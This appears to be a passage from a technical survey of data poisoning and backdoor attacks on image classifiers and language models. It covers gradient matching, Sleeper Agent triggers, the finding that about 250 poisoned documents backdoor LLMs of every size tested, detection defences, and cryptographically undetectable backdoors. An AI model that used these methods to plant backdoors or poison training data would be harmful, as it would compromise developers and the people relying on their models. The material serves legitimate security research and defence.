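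The attack also worked on networks trained from scratch. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 40 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the architecture and the classes, while feature collision never succeeded. Success fell sharply when the poisoned share dropped from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, although a single altered dog image occasionally made a ResNet20 classify a bird as a dog. Poisons made on ResNet20 worked more than 70 per cent of the time on two other architectures, but those made on VGG13, which lacks batch normalisation, did much worse on ResNet20.

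Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned CIFAR-10 data to Google Cloud AutoML, a service that hides its architecture and training method. With 0.5 per cent of the images poisoned, more than 15 per cent of attacks succeeded. The attacker still needed to know the rest of the training set, because the attack simulates training steps on it.

### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, avoid the simulation. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the model towards the error. The attacker can't do that, but can alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points the same way. The attack minimises

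1 − cos(∇L(t, y_adv), Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ))

where both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, yᵢ is the correct label of training image xᵢ, and Δᵢ is the small change to that image. If the desired gradient is (3, 4) and the poisons produce (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. Poisons that produce (4, −3) have a cosine of 0 and contribute nothing to the attack.

Gradient matching extends feature collision by matching gradients across all layers. The final layer's gradient depends only on the representation it receives and the label, so a poison that is labeled y_adv and collides perfectly with the target matches the target's gradient there exactly. Its gradients may still differ in the earlier layers, which also change when the victim trains from scratch.

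Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the victim's steps are small enough, ordinary training also reduces the attacker's loss at every step. However, the attacker optimises the alignment for only one set of parameters, so it may not last as training changes them. In a test on ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but was negative for most of the training on clean data.

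When the victim randomly cropped, shifted and flipped the training images and the attacker had not accounted for this, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 32.5 per cent. Applying similar random changes while making the poisons raised it to 91.25 per cent.

In their own comparison on ResNet-18, with 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a limit of 16 levels, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time, MetaPoison 42.5 per cent and Bullseye Polytope 3.75 per cent. Schwarzschild's benchmark for training from scratch halves the limit to 8 levels. Geiping and colleagues give these results for it:

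| Networks used to make the poisons | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more copies of the same network to the substitutes barely helps against a different architecture. Adding VGG11 raises the success rate on VGG11 from 7 to 35 per cent, but VGG11 is then no longer an unseen architecture. Collision-based attacks averaged less than 3 per cent on this benchmark. On a second version using TinyImageNet, a reduced set of photographs, Aghakhani and colleagues report that Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for gradient matching. However, the attacker and the victim both used VGG16 in that test.

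Gradient matching is fast enough to poison full-size ImageNet. It took less than four hours on a graphics card, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 days. With 0.05 per cent of the images altered by at most 8 levels, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of newly trained ResNet-18s. All the poisons come from one class, and an average class makes up only 0.1 per cent of ImageNet, so the attacker altered roughly half the pictures in the class.

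The test on Google Cloud AutoML gave weaker results. Geiping and colleagues tried one target in five training runs, changing pixel values by up to 32 levels in 0.1 per cent of ImageNet's training images. The attacker's chosen label was among the model's top five predictions in every run but ranked first in only one.

### Hidden triggers for networks trained from scratch

Geiping and colleagues use gradient matching to attack one chosen image. Souri and colleagues turned it into Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack on image classifiers. They replace the chosen image's gradient with the average gradient of many source-class images that contain the trigger and have the attacker's label. As in Saha's attack, the poisons don't contain the trigger.

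Matching alone produced a success rate of 33.95 per cent on ResNet-18. Two additional steps raised the rate to 85.27 per cent. The first was to choose the images with the largest gradients as poisons, because those images have more effect on training. The second was to retrain the substitute on the poisoned data four times during the search, so that it, like the victim's network, would have learned from poisons.

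Those results used 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The success rate was 72.48 per cent with 250 poisons, 49.76 per cent with 100 and 24.71 per cent with 50. Halving the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 8 levels reduced the success rate with 500 poisons to 37.32 per cent. The next table shows how well 500 poisons worked on different victim models at the 16-level limit.

| Substitutes | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
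|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-34, two of each | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four networks, without the victim's architecture | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, with the victim's architecture | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

An attacker who trains several kinds of substitute can plant a hidden trigger in an unseen architecture about half the time, at least with the same training data as the victim. On ImageNet, with 0.05 per cent of the images poisoned, the success rate was 44 per cent for ResNet-18 and 41 per cent for MobileNet-V2, but the attacker knew the architecture in those tests. Souri and colleagues warn that success rates vary widely with the choice of classes, from almost complete to very low.

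The attack can also spread its poisons across every class, so the attacker doesn't need to supply hundreds of pictures of one kind of object. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned this way, the attack still succeeded 41.90 per cent of the time.

### Language models and a fixed number of documents

All these attackers need substitutes because they can't choose the labels. An attacker who can choose them, like the one in the 2017 study by Chen and colleagues, can add training examples that pair the trigger with the desired answer. Someone who writes training text for a language model has the same control, because the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and the writer can supply both the trigger and the response that follows.

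Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which made larger models seem harder to poison because they learn from more text. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice as much text. They repeated each of these setups three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, producing 72 models.

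Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The backdoored model was supposed to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

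With 250 poisoned documents, every size of model exceeded 200 by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold.

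One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. But the runs with half and twice the text changed the amount of clean data without changing the model, and they suggest that dilution has little effect anyway.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, even when the poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning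 service, gave similar results.

The number of poisons needed can vary. Pythia needed more when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over several separate steps. More than 1,700 further steps of clean training also gradually weakened the German backdoor, and the rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisons.

The gibberish attack is also easy. It would disrupt a service but wouldn't make a model carry out a harmful plan, and more complex behaviour may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. They describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors persist more often in larger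 models, but that group had not planted them during pretraining.

An attacker must get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Carlini and others, who estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. That share is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents took up in the largest model's training text, so an attacker could alter far less text than estimated and still have enough. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but researchers have studied the feasibility of that route less.

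## Detecting backdoors from activations or from outputs alone

A defender's access to a model they suspect of having a backdoor depends on how they obtained it. Someone who trains a network on data collected from the web has both the network and the training data, including any poisoned examples. Someone who outsources the training gets only the finished network, with its weights, and a customer of an online service sees only the model's outputs.

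### Searching the training data

Consider a stop sign with a sticker on it, which an attacker has labelled as a speed limit. A network trained on it gives it the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but for a different reason, because it responds to the stop sign and the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to show in the activations. Their method has four steps:

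1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record every training example's representation at the last hidden layer, and group the examples by class.
3. Reduce each representation to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.

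K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster, then use it to classify the removed examples. The defender divides the number classified under their training label by the number classified under the most common other label. In ten comparisons, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

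Two tests avoid the computation of retraining, but they failed on a class of warning signs. The first checks whether one cluster is much smaller than the other. The poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71, while some clean classes split 30 to 70. The second, the silhouette score, measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was 0.09 for the warning signs with or without poison.

When a tenth of each MNIST class was poison, clustering the activations put 99.97 per cent of the digits in the right group, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pixels. It also worked when the researchers merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, so it could handle natural variety within a class. To repair a network, they gave the poisons their correct labels and continued training. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.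 All the poisons in these tests had a visible trigger and a wrong label.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the examples instead of clustering them. For each class, they subtract the average representation from every example's representation and find the direction v in which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector, the same direction that PCA puts first. Each example's score is

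τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

where R(x) is its representation and R̂ is the class average. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons they expect, and retrains from scratch.

Suppose a class has eight clean examples and two poisons, each represented by two numbers. The average of all ten representations is (0.8, 0.6), and the leading direction v is also (0.8, 0.6).

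| Examples | Representation | After centring | Position along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.6) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Two clean | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Two clean | (0, −1) | (−0.8, −1.6) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| Two clean | (−1, 0) | (−1.8, −0.6) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Two poisons | (4, 3) | (3.2, 2.4) | 4 | 16 |

A defender who expects two poisons removes the top three examples, which are both poisons and one clean example.

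Tran and colleagues prove that the ranking separates the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of poisons and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. In the example, σ² is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so the squared distance must be at least 15, and it is 25. The required distance between the averages grows as poisons get rarer, from 7.7σ at 10 per cent poison to 24.5σ at 1 per cent. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

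They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, using a ResNet and small triggers such as a single changed pixel. The table shows some of the results, including the share of triggered images that the network classified as the attacker's label.

| Attacker's label | Poisons added | Backdoor success before | Poisons left after removal | Backdoor success after retraining | Same images, clean network |
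|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The most effective attacks were the easiest to clean up. Tran and colleagues explain that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label so well, and the stronger signal makes the poisoned examples stand out. The same ranking failed on raw pixels, where training had not amplified the signal.

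Neither method was designed for poisons made by feature collision. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the collision to find them. A frog image made to resemble a plane in representation space is labelled as a frog, but its nearest neighbours there are mostly planes. The filter therefore removes any training example whose label isn't the most common among its k nearest neighbours. The defender should choose k to be more than twice the number of poisons, so that the poisons can't outnumber the real planes around them.

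They tested this on 16 sets of 50 poisons made with the method of Shafahi and colleagues, counting only sets that had succeeded against an undefended network.

| Filter | Poisons removed, out of 800 | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 5,000 | 799 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Examples furthest from their class average | 395 | 1.0% | 50% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 | 1.0% | 37.5% |
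| Random removal | 84 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

In a dataset of 50,000 images, 0.6 per cent is about 300 clean images. Against Convex Polytope, the filter also found nearly all the poisons, but it removed 4.3 per cent of the clean images, or about 21 out of 500, to eliminate five poisons. Papernot and McDaniel used neighbours' labels to check inputs at test time, whereas this filter applies them to the training data. Peri and colleagues left out attacks that use a trigger.

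### When poisons don't stand out

All these methods assume that poisons and clean examples are in different places in representation space. Saha and colleagues tested that assumption by running the spectral method on their hidden-trigger poisons, which have correct labels and contain no trigger. They gave the defence the identity of the poisoned class, which a real defender wouldn't know. The class held 800 clean images and 100 poisons, and the defence removed 135 images.

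It removed no poisons in eight of the ten pairs of classes, 8 in another and 55 in the last. Removing 135 images at random would have caught 15 poisons on average, so the ranking did worse than chance in nine of the pairs. In those pairs, the poisons must have been unusually close to the class average along the leading direction, because the ranking would have caught poisons scattered evenly among the clean images at about the random rate. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images, but that would explain only results near chance.

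The defense can miss the poisons when the clean images vary more than the poisons differ from them. Suppose four clean images are at (6, 0), four at (−6, 0) and two poisons at (0, 3). The leading direction is horizontal, so every clean image scores 36 and both poisons score 0. The defender therefore removes only clean images. The victim in Saha's attack had also frozen the encoder, so training couldn't amplify the difference in the way Tran and colleagues describe.

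In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a support vector machine on labelled examples to separate poisoned from clean representations. It was only 68 to 77 per cent accurate in three tests, so a method without labels would struggle to find two distinct clusters. However, they argue that the two groups lie in different linear subspaces, which can intersect, so the groups can overlap. Their algorithm weights each example based on this structure, and they report that it detects more than 90 per cent of poisoned classes and 95 per cent of poisoned examples on traffic signs and ImageNet.

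Those tests included hidden triggers and TaCT, an attack that adds triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The network then learns to respond to the trigger only on images from the source class, which weakens the trigger's signal.

Faint triggers and clean networks provide further evidence against separation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 can leave poisoned and clean representations poorly separated, although Tran and colleagues had some success with such triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. Activation clustering couldn't distinguish image sets containing these triggers from clean sets, and many clean sets got high silhouette scores, so a defender relying on those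 scores would have raised false alarms.

The assumption holds well for the attacks these methods were designed to catch, in which a visible trigger and a wrong label push the network towards a distinct response. It is much less reliable when the attacker has shaped the representations, so finding nothing suspicious is poor evidence that a dataset is clean.

### Rebuilding the trigger from the weights

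Someone who downloads a trained network without its training data can't look for poisoned examples, but can look for the trigger itself. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol is in the picture. For each class, its method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class.

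The search can be written as

minimise Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y) + λ|m|

where f is the network, y is the class under test and Δ is a pattern of pixels. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the original image the pattern covers. The loss L is low when the network chooses y, and the sum runs over a set of clean images. The last term penalises a large mask.

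In a network with five classes, the smallest successful masks might cover 60, 55, 70, 9 and 65 pixels. The fourth is suspicious because it normally takes a large pattern to override what is in the picture, and a backdoor lets a small one do it.

This search is a targeted adversarial attack by the defender on their own network, except that a single pattern has to work on many images and the penalty limits its area. Yao and colleagues ran almost the same search to design the trigger for their latent backdoor. Every network, even a clean one, has some pattern that works, so the defender can only compare the patterns' sizes. The triggers found in normally trained networks show that a small pattern doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

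Wang, Li and colleagues describe other limits. The search must run once per class, so a network with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 searches. Large triggers are hard to find because the method looks for unusually small ones. A backdoor that affects only one source class may also escape detection, since no small pattern then works on every image. Finally, the method needs a class to test, so it can't find a latent backdoor in a public teacher network that lacks the target class.

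### Testing a model through queries

A customer who can only send inputs has to search for a trigger without gradients. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses simulated annealing, which changes a candidate trigger at random, keeps changes that help and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, so the search can escape local optima. A successful search recovers the trigger, the label it produces and how often it works. The paper covers eight attacks, five architectures and five datasets, and reports better results than methods with more access.

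Other detectors also assume little access. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) uses the network's outputs and at most about 30 clean examples. *AEVA* (2021) uses only the network's final label and 40 clean images per class. It tries to determine whether the network has a backdoor and which label the backdoor produces.

Such a search can be expensive because it takes many queries. If an auditor tries 1,000 candidate triggers for each of ten classes and tests every candidate on 40 images, the search takes 400,000 queries, or $960 at the $2.40 per 1,000 that Clarifai once charged. For 1,000 classes, it would take 40 million queries and cost $96,000. An attacker looking for an adversarial example can stop after the first success on one image, but an auditor who finds nothing has to cover every class and still can't be sure the model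 has no backdoor. A service that tracks similar queries might also block the auditor.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) feed a fixed set of patterns to the network and analyse its outputs, which avoids a new search for every model. This takes few queries, but the patterns have to reveal triggers that the auditor has never seen.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

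Better search methods can't detect every backdoor from outputs alone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect using only queries. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier, and the trainer keeps a secret key and sells applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

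The construction uses a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The checker overrides the classifier if the signature is valid and does nothing otherwise.

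An image has plenty of room for a digital signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and Caffenet takes 154,587 colour values as input. An attacker could sign everything in the image except the lowest bit of 512 colour values, then write the signature into those bits. No colour value would change by more than 1 level out of 255.

A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, so the two have practically identical accuracy. Simulated annealing can't work toward a trigger step by step, because an almost valid signature has no more effect than a random one. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

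The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker is hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature checker can be built as a four-layer network, which might blend into a large model, but they don't prove that it would. Adding the checker also makes the network larger, and a customer who specified the architecture, as in Gu and colleagues' scenario, could compare the network with that specification.

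A second result covers defenders who see every weight and all the training data, but only for particular kinds of network. The main one uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The trainer draws the weights gᵢ and offsets bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, so that adding a secret vector to x shifts every gᵢ · x by close to a whole number plus a half. Adding a half inside the brackets reverses the sign of a cosine. Suppose two features have cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 and output weights of 2 and −1. The total is 0.8, so the label is +1. Adding the secret vector changes the cosines to −0.6 and −0.4 and the total to −0.8, which flips the label.

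To detect this backdoor, a defender would have to notice that the random weights are too regular in one secret direction. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same difficulty for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A defender using spectral signatures couldn't find the direction either without solving the lattice problem. A similar construction for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

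This white-box backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The trigger is the same vector for every input, so anyone who sees an input with and without it can recover the key by subtraction. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive gradient descent on every layer, which is how most developers train networks.

### What an auditor can still do

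The theorems show that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but not that attackers use them or that someone who can only poison data could plant one. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces, and cite spectral signatures as the reason. Testing for ordinary backdoors is therefore still worthwhile, but passing the tests doesn't prove that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor.

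A customer could instead check how the trainer made the model. Cryptographic proofs can show that a trainer ran a specified algorithm on specified data. Since the white-box backdoor is hidden in the random numbers, the customer must also supply these numbers or verify where they came from. The proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also don't help a customer who hires the trainer for expertise and so can't specify the algorithm.

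More training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, by adding one layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. But a customer who tried to train such a network would see that its weights didn't move, which should make them suspicious.

Another option is to average the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which cancels the effect of changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the attacker could also corrupt the model's answers throughout the area around a chosen input.

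The 2024 paper describes a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them. It compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The defender queries the model on random inputs, never on the suspicious input itself, and uses the outputs to work out the correct answer for the suspicious input.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 37 + 45. The defender picks a random number, such as 20, and has the program compute 37 + 20 = 57 and 45 − 20 = 25. The program then adds 57 and 25 and returns 82, the right answer, so the defender never has to enter 37 + 45. If the program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of questions, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

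This works because the answers to different addition questions are related. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for machine learning when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, a group that includes shallow decision trees. The attacker can alter the model in any way, and the defender only needs to query it. But the defender must assume something about the true labels, and nobody has a formula of this kind that relates the label of one street photograph to the labels of others. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models.

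### Text and code

Activation clustering also worked on text in its original tests. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned a classifier of film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method separated all the poisons from the genuine reviews. A summary of the smaller cluster's most common topics listed the signature with words such as "good" and "fun", so a defender could also identify the trigger.

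*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies spectral signatures in models that process code. The backdoor attacks in its tests succeeded every time, even when only 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

These methods are harder to apply to large language models. Clustering and spectral signatures compare examples with the same label, but ordinary training text has no such labels, so the defender has to group it another way. Poisons can also be extremely rare. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used made up 0.00016 per cent of their largest model's training text. If poisons made up the same share of the examples a defender compared, the spectral guarantee would require the clean and poisoned averages to be about 1,900σ apart.

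Rebuilding a trigger also works differently in text than in images. A pixel's value can change gradually, so gradients can guide the search, but a phrase changes one whole token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. A defender with the weights can narrow the search, but one who sees only outputs has less information to work with.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 method for planting backdoors in some neural networks and language models so that even a defender with all the weights can't efficiently detect them. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that compute the same thing. This method requires much stronger cryptographic assumptions than the signature-based backdoor of 2022.
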